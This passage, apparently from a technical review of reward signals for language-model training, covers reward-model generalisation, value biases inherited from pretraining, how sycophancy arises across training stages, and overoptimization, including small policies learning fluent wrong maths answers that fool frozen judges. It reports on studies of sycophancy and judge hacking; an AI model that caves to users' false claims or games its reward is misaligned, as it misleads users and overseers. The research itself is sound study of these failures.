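| Sure | 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.40 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward falls exactly as much as the reward for "Nope", so the change does not help rank "Sure" against "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with fixed representations and one-token responses, a log-ratio reward stays at 50% accuracy on tokens missing from training, while a linear head can rank them correctly if its representations separate good tokens from bad ones.

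A controlled experiment with longer responses gave a more extreme result. Both kinds of reward model were trained to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four handwritten responses of each type. Both reached 100% accuracy on these responses. On paraphrases, the linear head still scored 100%, but the log-ratio scored about 2%, so it almost always preferred the disagreeing response.

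They then trained six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets. For one test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish.

| Training data | Test | Linear head (%) | Log-ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
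| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The linear head was more accurate than the log-ratio on paraphrases and translations, but it lost 8.7 points of accuracy while the log-ratio lost 4.4. It was already more accurate on the original responses, which Razin and colleagues explain by noting that new test responses also express familiar content in new words.

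The gap on RewardBench mathematics is much larger, but Garg and colleagues' results suggest that these pairs contain a feature unrelated to correctness. The linear head may have learned that feature, so its 98.8% score is weak evidence that it recognizes correct mathematics in new wording.

The order reversed when models trained on UltraFeedback were tested on mathematics and code, where the log-ratio scored about 10 points higher. Models trained on RewardMATH were near chance on chat and code with either method, so the evidence for the reversal comes from only one of the two training sets. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of the reversal open.

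*Base-Model Likelihoods and Instruction-Tuned Judges as Reward Signals* also trained models to give a yes-or-no verdict and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. The main conclusions for the linear head held for these models too. Removing the reference model from the log-ratio did not eliminate the gap, so the problem lies in scoring a response by its own tokens.

### What carries over to an untrained base model

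All of these are trained reward models, and the argument about learning concerns the effects of preference training. The 2% accuracy on paraphrases is therefore not evidence of how a base model without that training would do. The finding applies more directly to the ratio of a DPO model to its fine-tuned starting point, which Xu and colleagues used as a reward, because DPO trains this kind of log-ratio.

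The dependence on particular tokens does carry over, since any likelihood reward sums the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Synonyms also split probability. If a base model gives "Yes" and "Sure" a probability of 0.3 each and "No" 0.4, "No" scores highest even though agreement has a total probability of 0.6.

A developer can measure the effect of wording by writing several paraphrases of each response, having someone check that the meaning is unchanged, and scoring every combination. Suppose three versions of a good response have log-probabilities of −40, −46 and −52, and three versions of a bad one have −43, −49 and −55. The good response scores higher when the originals (−40 and −43) are compared, but in only six of the nine possible comparisons. A developer who tested only the originals would miss this. The same test works for judges, and it should include pairs in which only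 one response has been paraphrased, because paraphrasing both can remove a difference in style that affected the reward.

### Changing the scoring model

Two reward models can have similar accuracy and still favour different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model ranked possible answers.

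The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of concern, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", relate to individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", relate to relationships. Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

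Both the Gemma and Llama reward models put more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, but the gap was smaller for Llama. On average, the top ten included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. With positive questions, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma reward models did so for words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the pattern stayed the same when the question was about the worst thing. The scores may therefore reflect which words each model treats as familiar or suitable answers, as well as its values.

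To find the source of the split between agency and communion, Christian and colleagues examined the log-probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it existed before any preference training. This matters especially for likelihood rewards, which use a base model's log-probabilities directly as the reward, with no preference data to correct them.

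### The mixture-weighted log-ratio

The two models were also compared directly. Any two models define a log-ratio reward, which is the reward that would turn the first into the second under training with a KL penalty. Ranking every token by this ratio is a poor way to see what the second model favours, because the ratio can be huge when both probabilities are tiny, and the top of the list fills with tokens that neither model would ever write.

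The remedy is to multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If the first model gives a token probability $p$ and the second gives it $q$, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

$$\frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q-\log p).$$

| Token | $p$ | $q$ | Log-ratio | Mixture-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| "Love" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Stray fragment | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 13.82 | 0.000007 |

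In this invented example, the raw ratio ranks the stray fragment far above "Freedom", and the weighting reduces the fragment's score to almost zero. Swapping the models changes the sign of every score but not its size, so reading the same list in reverse shows what the first model favours.

Christian and colleagues checked the measure by fine-tuning Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The mixture-weighted ratio and one other measure recovered these words best out of the eight tried, and the team preferred the mixture-weighted ratio because it is symmetric.

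They then compared the real instruction-tuned models on the "greatest thing ever" question. "Freedom" was the token that most favoured Llama 3.2 3B over Gemma 2 2B. "Love" favoured Gemma more than any other token except a formatting mark for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" on this comparison in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The pairings reuse the same models and a single question, so they are not 21 independent confirmations.

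The measure is good for comparing models but not for training one, because with the extra weight it is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other. It also works only for very short answers, since any long response has a probability close to zero, which makes the weighted score close to zero too.

### How long the difference lasts

Preference training reduces the gap between base models but may not remove it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On another dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely overcome the difference. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma, and their gap with both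 other families remained at that size.

Two publicly released reward models still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the underlying language model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve that model's leanings. We therefore can't tell from these models how much data ordinary training would need to remove the difference.

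This shows that a developer who picks a scorer by accuracy alone is also picking its values. We can't say which model is right, since "the greatest thing ever" has no correct answer. A useful test is to score the same responses with models from several families and read the cases where they disagree most.

Agreement between scorers is limited evidence that they are right, because they can share errors. The five best judges in the PRIMEAPE study agreed with one another more than with people. When one judge got a comparison wrong, a given other judge also got it wrong 69% of the time. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

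### Fault or means of control

Sensitivity to the prompt is sometimes desirable. If a developer tells a judge to value brevity, some of its verdicts should change. A likelihood reward depends on this sensitivity even more, because the developer can state what is wanted only in the text before the response. But an instruction can change more than the developer intended, as when a mismatched system prompt reversed many of the endogenous reward's rankings.

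A developer can test whether a new instruction controls the judge by deciding in advance which verdicts should change. Suppose the instruction is to prefer the shorter response when both are correct. The developer collects 100 pairs in which both responses are correct and the judge currently prefers the longer one, and 100 pairs in which only one response is correct. If 60 verdicts change in the first set and 5 in the second, the instruction works reasonably well. If 60 change in the first set and 55 in the second, the instruction has mostly made the judge unreliable. Repeated runs with the old prompt show how many changes to expect by chance.

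Human ratings can also change with wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared how harmful the same person rated similarly worded prompts on a 100-point scale. It classed 11.6% of 673 observations as strongly inconsistent, including cases where two prompts with the same meaning received ratings more than 30 points apart. Perfect stability is therefore too high a standard for a judge. But annotators' inconsistencies can partly cancel out across a group, while a single judge with a fixed prompt may repeat the same error on every response.

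For training, it makes sense to fix the criteria and average the reward over both response orders and a few equivalent wordings, if the budget allows the extra calls. Averaging over paraphrases of the response is harder to justify when style is part of the goal, because it would also remove the difference in reward between a clear sentence and a clumsy one.

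## Checking for sycophantic agreement

Adding a user's opinion to a conversation needs a separate test from other changes in wording, because it can consistently bias a reward towards sycophancy, which is agreement whether or not the user is right. A judge may rate a response higher because it matches the user's opinion. A likelihood reward may favour agreement because agreement is common in the text the scorer learned from. A policy trained on either reward may become sycophantic, but it may also have been sycophantic before training, so it needs its own test.

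### One prompt pair for three tests

These two prompts differ only in the user's view:

- "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra. What is the capital of Australia?"
- "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?"

To test a likelihood reward, a developer scores the same two responses, "It is Canberra" and "It is Sydney", after each prompt. A third prompt with no opinion gives a baseline. The log-probabilities might look like this:

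| User's view | "It is Canberra" | "It is Sydney" | Canberra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | −1.5 | −5.0 | 3.5 |
| None | −2.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Sydney | −3.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Changing the user's stated view shifts the score gap between the right and wrong answers by 4 points, and the wrong answer ranks first when the user says Sydney. The responses stay the same, so their length and word choice can't explain the shift.

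Mentioning a word makes it more probable later in the text, so part of the shift may still not come from agreement. A control prompt can mention Sydney without endorsing it, for example "Sydney is a city in Australia." If that sentence alone cuts the lead from 2.0 to 0.5, the mention accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 points lost. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that a bare mention of an option had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

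To test a judge, the developer shows it each prompt with both responses, in both orders, and asks which response is better. Suppose the judge gives Canberra a probability of 0.98 when the user says Canberra and 0.88 when the user says Sydney. Its written verdict is Canberra both times, so the developer can see the shift only in the probabilities.

To test a policy, the developer samples many answers to both prompts before and after training. If the Sydney prompt raises the rate of wrong answers by 8 percentage points before training and by 28 after, the policy has become more sycophantic. To find out whether the scorer's reaction to the user's opinion caused the change, the developer repeats the training with that opinion deleted from the scorer's input.

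All three tests need many questions, including some where the model starts out wrong and the user is right. Otherwise a model that ignores every correction would get a perfect score.

### Early evidence on the origin of sycophancy

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with a stated view, then asked the models whether they agreed with a claim about that view. Larger models agreed with the user more often, even when they were only pretrained, and reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference. Perez and colleagues suggested that this happens because pretraining text contains many discussions between people with similar views.

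The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's models in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* and got a different result. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. Matching Anthropic's prompt more closely changed these figures only to 56.7% and 52.6%. Two later instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. Nobody has established why the two companies' base models differed.

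*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy increased with both scale and instruction tuning in Google's PaLM models. It rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model. That tuning was supervised training on task examples, so human raters' preference for agreement can't explain the increase.

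When the user gave no opinion, nearly all of the tuned models rejected false claims such as "1 + 1 = 956446" almost every time, but they tended to accept the same claims when the user agreed with them. Further training on examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether the claim was true fixed this in the larger models.

The main evidence against human preferences comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses using 23 features, then used those features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

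*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) further limits the scope of this explanation. Across three preference datasets, people's preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

### Truth margin and manipulation sensitivity

These studies mostly counted how often a model gave the user's answer. That count combines how strongly the model favoured the truth with how far the user swayed the model. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured the two separately in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters.

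Each question offered a true answer $a$ and a plausible false one $b$. The truth margin is the model's preference for the truth under a neutral prompt:

$$S_0=\log P(a)-\log P(b).$$

If $S_t$ is the same quantity under pressure, manipulation sensitivity is the size of the change, $\Delta S=S_t-S_0$. The answer flips when pressure reduces the margin by more than its original value, that is, when $-\Delta S>S_0$.

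The study applied 13 kinds of pressure to questions that each model could already answer. Eight endorsed the false answer:

| Pressure | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the false answer | 55% |
| A random person endorses it | 46% |
| A majority endorses it | 21% |
| The user believes it, at four levels from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| The user offers money for it | 33% |

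The other five were controls that endorsed no answer. In four, the user claimed to be a child, an undergraduate, a PhD or a professor, and in the fifth the user offered a reward. Each flipped fewer than 1% of answers, so the endorsement causes the effect.

In 17 of 23 matched pairs, the tuned model was more robust than its base version under whichever type of pressure hurt each model most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B.

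An invented example shows how tuning can have opposite effects. A base model with a margin of 2 keeps its answer if pressure reduces that margin by 1.5. A small tuned model might have a margin of 3 but lose 4, so it changes its answer. A large tuned model with a margin of 12 can lose the same 4 and keep its answer.

On identical items, tuning increased the median truth margin by 10.75, while pressure reduced the margin by 2.67 more in the tuned models than in the base models. The flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%. Most of the tuned models' extra sensitivity to pressure reflects the wider spread of their log-probabilities. After adjusting for this spread, De Marez and colleagues found no clear average difference in sensitivity. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, however, tuning increased the margin only modestly, and the tuned models appeared more sensitive even after the adjustment.

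Scaling helps tuned models both by widening their margin and by reducing how much they lose under pressure. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the tuned versions' median margin grew by 7.68 and the loss under pressure shrank by 1.44. For base models, the margin grew by only 2.88 and the loss under pressure increased by 0.85. The paired comparisons cover just 87 distinct questions, so the exact sizes are less certain than the overall pattern.

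The distinction probably matters for rewards too, although this is an inference from how models answer questions. If pressure cuts a margin from 12 to 8, a judge's probability for the correct verdict barely changes, from 0.999994 to 0.9997. With a log-probability reward, the correct response's lead shrinks by 4 points. A large truth margin should therefore protect a judge's probability much better than a log-probability reward.

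### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yao and colleagues used the same decomposition to follow five model families through training, using 13 checkpoints, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested how the models responded to opinions stated alongside a multiple-choice question and to objections raised after they had answered.

| Stage | Opinion stated with the question | "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" |
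|---|---|---|
| Base | A professor's or user's claim moves the log-odds about 1 point more than a bare mention | Most base models drop at most 20% of correct answers at any level of confidence, and almost none of their firmest |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Models hold their answers more firmly | Tülu-3 gives up more answers than at any other stage |
| DPO | Models become firmer still | The rate falls in Tülu-3 and rises in OLMo-2 |
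| Released model | The margin over the next-best answer is 2 to 20 times the base model's; in three families, a professor's or user's claim moves the log-odds 2 to 4 points more than a mention | Models drop over half of their least firm correct answers and 6% to 52% of their firmest |

Base models already gave more weight to some sources than others. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions, such as a professor's claim against an unreliable stranger's, in each base model and its released version. Both versions gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases, so later training mostly changed the strength of an existing tendency.

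When the user replied "I think the answer is X", the trained models switched answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. At every trained stage, OLMo-2 switched on all the answers it was most confident in, while Qwen2.5-Instruct switched on about a quarter. This behaviour is hard to defend as learning from evidence, because for most families the model's initial confidence had little effect on whether it switched.

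These results explain some of the disagreement between studies. Perez and colleagues put the opinion in the question, where base models do defer, while many later studies raised an objection after the model had answered. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded that base models defer much less than tuned models and that later tuning creates most of the susceptibility. Yao and colleagues' separate measurements suggest that this conclusion is too simple when the opinion is in the question.

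*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also tested every training stage of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The table averages its results over the three model families.

| Sycophancy (%) | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer after a rebuttal | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agreeing with a stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
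| Flattering or validating the user in advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the increase in the last two rows. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards, so a policy can become more sycophantic even when its reward isn't based on human preferences.

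The first row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers, but the content of the objections explains at least part of the conflict. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to appeals to authority, justifications and citations. Llama-3.1-8B, the only base model in both studies, gave up 59.0% of its correct answers in Yang and colleagues' test and about half in Yao and colleagues' test when the objection named an alternative. The content of the objections may not explain the whole conflict, since Yao and colleagues cite another study in which small base models dropped about half of their answers after a bare challenge.

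### Scorers that see an opinion or a rebuttal

None of the studies discussed here uses the same test to measure how a user's opinion affects base-model likelihoods and instruction-tuned judges. The closest experiment on judges is in *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025). They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer in several ways. The table shows averages across eight tuned models.

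| How the model saw the other answer | Gave up a correct answer | Adopted it when initially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Beside its own answer, as a judge | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| As a user's rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| As "The answer should be X" | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The same model usually made better use of the other answer when it judged the two side by side. GPT-4o mini was an exception. It gave up correct answers more often as a judge (35.7%) than after a rebuttal with full reasoning (26.8%). A blunt assertion swayed models more than an argument did, which suggests that they were often responding to the user's insistence.

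The judge's prompt in this experiment didn't include a user, so the result doesn't show how much an opinion in the conversation would change a verdict. It does suggest deleting the opinion from the judging prompt when the quality of a response doesn't depend on it.

Two studies of written feedback come closer to testing that shift. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The comments were more positive when users said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when users said they disliked it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models also evaluated the same account less critically when it was presented as the user's own, and less critically still when the prompt said that the user had been feeling sad. A judge's numerical ratings would plausibly shift in the same direction,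 but this is an inference.

Yao and colleagues' base-model results are fairly direct evidence that likelihood rewards can favor agreement with the user. They measured the probabilities of answer letters, which are likelihoods of one-token responses, and these moved towards the user's claim. We don't know whether the likelihoods of full-length responses move as much. Follow-up likelihood, which scores a response by how probable a satisfied remark from the user would be, seems especially prone to rewarding agreement, because people are probably less likely to write "That makes perfect sense!" after someone corrects them.

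Deleting the user's opinion from the prompt is also less useful for a likelihood reward. A good reply might begin "It's a common mistake, but Sydney isn't the capital." That opening is improbable if the prompt no longer contains the mistake, so a helpful correction would get a lower reward.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward makes a policy agree with false beliefs more often. Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Let $p$ be the original probability of agreeing with the false belief. Let $M_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over agreeing responses and $M_0$ the average over the others. After training, the probability of agreement is

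$$p'=\frac{pM_1}{pM_1+(1-p)M_0}.$$

Agreement increases exactly when $M_1>M_0$. Suppose the policy agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing response earns 0.1 more than every correction, and $\beta=0.1$. Then $M_1/M_0$ is about 2.7, and agreement rises to 40%. From a starting rate of 1%, agreement would rise only to 2.7%. A policy that rarely agrees with the user's error therefore has some protection against a biased reward.

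When training pressure is weak, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. Under stronger pressure, a few very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every correction earns 0, while 90% of agreeing responses earn −0.05 and 10% earn 0.3. Agreement earns less on average, but with $\beta=0.1$ the rare high rewards make $M_1$ about 2.6 times $M_0$, so agreement increases.

The reward can favor agreement because of human comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, whether agreeing responses or corrections earn more on average depends only on the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing response when the two are compared. If people mildly prefer agreement in most pairs but strongly prefer the correction in a few, corrections can still earn more on average.

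To measure how often reward models favour sycophantic agreement, researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each question containing a user's mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Because corrective responses scored higher on most prompts, an average over all prompts could hide the increase in sycophancy on the others.

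The formula applies to any fixed reward, including a judge's score or a likelihood. The experiments used trained reward models, so extending the result to likelihoods is an inference. Suppose the policy agrees 40% of the time, using one stock sentence, and corrects the user 60% of the time, with six wordings at 10% each. Training it with its own log-probability as the reward and $\beta=1$ squares these probabilities before rescaling them. Agreement then has a weight of 0.16 and the corrections have a combined weight of 0.06, so agreement rises to 73%. A likelihood reward can therefore amplify agreement even when correction is more common, because agreement has fewer wordings.

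Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses when the user's belief is false. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such agreement is $\beta\log(M_1/M_0)$, or zero if this is negative. In the first example it is 0.1, which equals the extra reward for agreement. They did not test this minimal penalty in training. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

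A reward can also reduce sycophancy without using the correct answers. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a policy answer each true-or-false question many times and predict how often it would give each answer. The reward favours accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. If the user insists on "true", the policy might predict 80% "true" when only 60% of its answers are "true". "False" is then twice as common as predicted and gets a higher reward, despite being the minority answer.

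Training with this reward made the policy less likely to change its answers under user pressure (4% of the time, down from 23%) and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. This shows that a reward taken from the policy's own outputs doesn't have to reinforce agreement with the user, although this reward is neither a likelihood nor a judge's verdict.

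## Training against each reward and watching for overoptimization

Training reinforces whatever the scorer overrates, and sycophancy is one example. To detect overoptimization, a developer needs a more trusted measure of quality, often called the gold measure, that isn't used in training.

### Why likelihood training favours predictable text

Suppose a frozen scoring model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A policy that copies these probabilities earns an average reward of −1.03, while one that always picks the first token earns −0.69. No mixture of the three can beat that, because an average never exceeds its largest member. For a scorer $p$ and a context $s$,

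$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log p(y\mid s)]=\sum_v\pi(v\mid s)\log p(v\mid s)\le\max_v\log p(v\mid s).$$

Unless two tokens tie as the most probable, the two sides are equal only when the policy puts all its weight on the most probable token. Wang and colleagues prove this for one token at a time in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. The same holds for whole responses, as with the endogenous reward.

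A KL penalty makes the result less extreme. If the policy starts as a copy of the scorer and $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the first token a probability of 0.66 instead of 1. With $\beta=0.1$, that probability is 0.996.

Entropy, the average of minus the log-probability over the policy's own choices, measures how much variety is left. In this example it starts at 1.03 and reaches zero when only one token remains. In an essay, the most probable next word is often the most ordinary one, so a policy that loses entropy this way drifts towards stock phrasing. This drift is the triviality bias. In sample responses from Wang and colleagues, the policy trained on log-probability became wordier and more repetitive.

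### Correcting the bias with a log-ratio

Their correction compares a model before and after fine-tuning on good writing. If a token has probability $q$ before the fine-tuning and $p$ after it, its reward is

$$r=\log p+k\,(1-p)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{p+\varepsilon}{q+\varepsilon}.$$

The last factor is large when fine-tuning made the token much more likely. The middle factor shrinks the correction for tokens that are almost certain, and $\varepsilon$ keeps the ratio finite when $q$ is close to zero. The main experiments use $k=3$, $\lambda=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$. Four invented tokens show the effect.

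| Token | $q$ | $p$ | $\log p$ | Correction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| More likely after fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 2.63 | 1.43 |
| Unchanged | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| Less likely after fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −4.85 | −7.85 |

Log-probability alone ranks the nearly certain token first. With the correction, the token that fine-tuning promoted comes first.

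Without a KL penalty, the best policy under the corrected reward still makes the same choice every time, although Wang and colleagues argue that this reward favours varied text. The corrected reward is a fixed number for each token in a given context, so the averaging argument applies to it too. The correction changes which text the policy converges on and may slow the convergence.

For the main writing experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a dataset of 20,000 writing samples, then ran 1,000 reinforcement learning updates on prompts from the other half. The reward was averaged over a response's tokens. They also added the dataset's own text to each group of eight responses, so the training used good examples as well as likelihoods. The last column shows the average across six domains, from law to advertising.

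| Score | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, questions | HelloBench, creative text | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 57.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 83.1 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 68.0 |
| Then trained on log-probability | 84.5 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Or trained on the corrected reward | 86.3 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Plain log-probability still outperformed fine-tuning in three of the four columns. The study therefore shows falling entropy, but not the drop in overall quality that overoptimization would eventually cause. The clearest sign of harm is in DeepWriter-8B, an existing writing model. Its literature and arts score fell from 70.6 to 69.6 with log-probability as the reward and rose to 74.2 with the correction.

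These writing scores all come from model judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for LongBench-Write and WritingBench and GPT-4o for HelloBench. Judges of this kind did little better than chance on subjective writing in *Beyond Correctness*, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence that people would prefer the results. The corrected reward's scores also depend on $k$ and $\lambda$, which Wang and colleagues chose using the same benchmarks they report. With both set to 1, the corrected reward scored below plain log-probability on six of the nine measures.

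Both parts of the formula seem necessary. Training on the correction term alone lowered the WritingBench average to 66.0, below the fine-tuned model's score. Keeping both parts but removing the factor $(1-p)^{\lambda}$ gave 68.9, below the score from training on plain log-probability.

Mathematics is a firmer test because the answers can be checked. The correction also helps here, but by less than two percentage points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.1% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning, 48.9% with log-probability as the reward and 50.2% with the correction. The corresponding averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 30.9%, 31.9% and 33.6%.

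Wang and colleagues measured diversity only by entropy, which fell during training with both rewards, but more slowly with the correction. They did not measure how much essays on the same prompt differed, which is closer to what a reader means by variety.

In a separate check, three commercial models picked out the best sentences in 10,000 outputs. The average log-probability per token was −1.11 for those sentences and −1.08 for the rest, so likelihood alone scored the best sentences slightly lower. The correction reversed the order, with averages of −0.80 and −0.93. When the reward selected as many sentences from each text as the models had, it matched 20.7% of their choices without the correction and 35.8% with it.

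### Small policies trained against frozen judges

A judge reward gives credit for every wrong answer that the judge accepts, although it doesn't favour predictable wording by design. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how far small policies exploit the judge's errors on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions.

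The judges were frozen instruction-tuned models. Each received a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and the reward was based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty. Every 5 to 10 steps, Wang tested the policy on 200 held-out problems with greedy decoding. A control run used the same recipe with correctness as the reward. The table shows the change from the start to step 150 for the three main Qwen2.5 judges and the control.

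| Policy | Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B judge | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B judge | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B judge | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Correct answers | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B judge | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B judge | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B judge | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
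| 1.5B | Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

The full study covers 12 pairings of policy and judge, and average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 points (about one standard error) in any of them. With the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, at most 58% of the answers the judge accepted were correct at the start (33 out of 57), and at most 27% were correct by step 150 (25 out of 91).

In the control, the same recipe was used to train on correct answers instead of a judge's reward. On a larger test of 500 problems, this raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The recipe can therefore improve this policy, and the judge reward held it back. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so its failure to improve under a judge may just mean that the training was too short. Short training would not explain its steep losses under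 weak judges, because the control had no similar losses.

Wang also measured how much room for error the policy had used up. For each pairing, a threshold on the judge's score was set so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers above that threshold. If it begins at $f_0$ and later reaches $f$, the fooled fraction is

$$h=\frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}.$$

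For the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86, so

$$h=\frac{0.86-0.265}{1-0.265}=\frac{0.595}{0.735}=0.81.$$

The policy had raised the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 81% of the possible increase from its initial value to 100%. With the 7B judge, the same policy reached about 37%.

The wrong answers that pass are mostly fluent. In one, the policy set up the problem correctly and worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these to get 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge scored this solution 0.82. A developer skimming the outputs could easily miss this error.

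Accuracy on the training problems was also misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings because the policies were concentrating on answers they already favoured. By step 50, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy trained against the 3B judge had risen 23 points with random sampling but only 3.5 points with greedy decoding. The control runs showed the same pattern, so early gains in sampled accuracy are not evidence of a good reward.

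### What the GSM8K study could not separate

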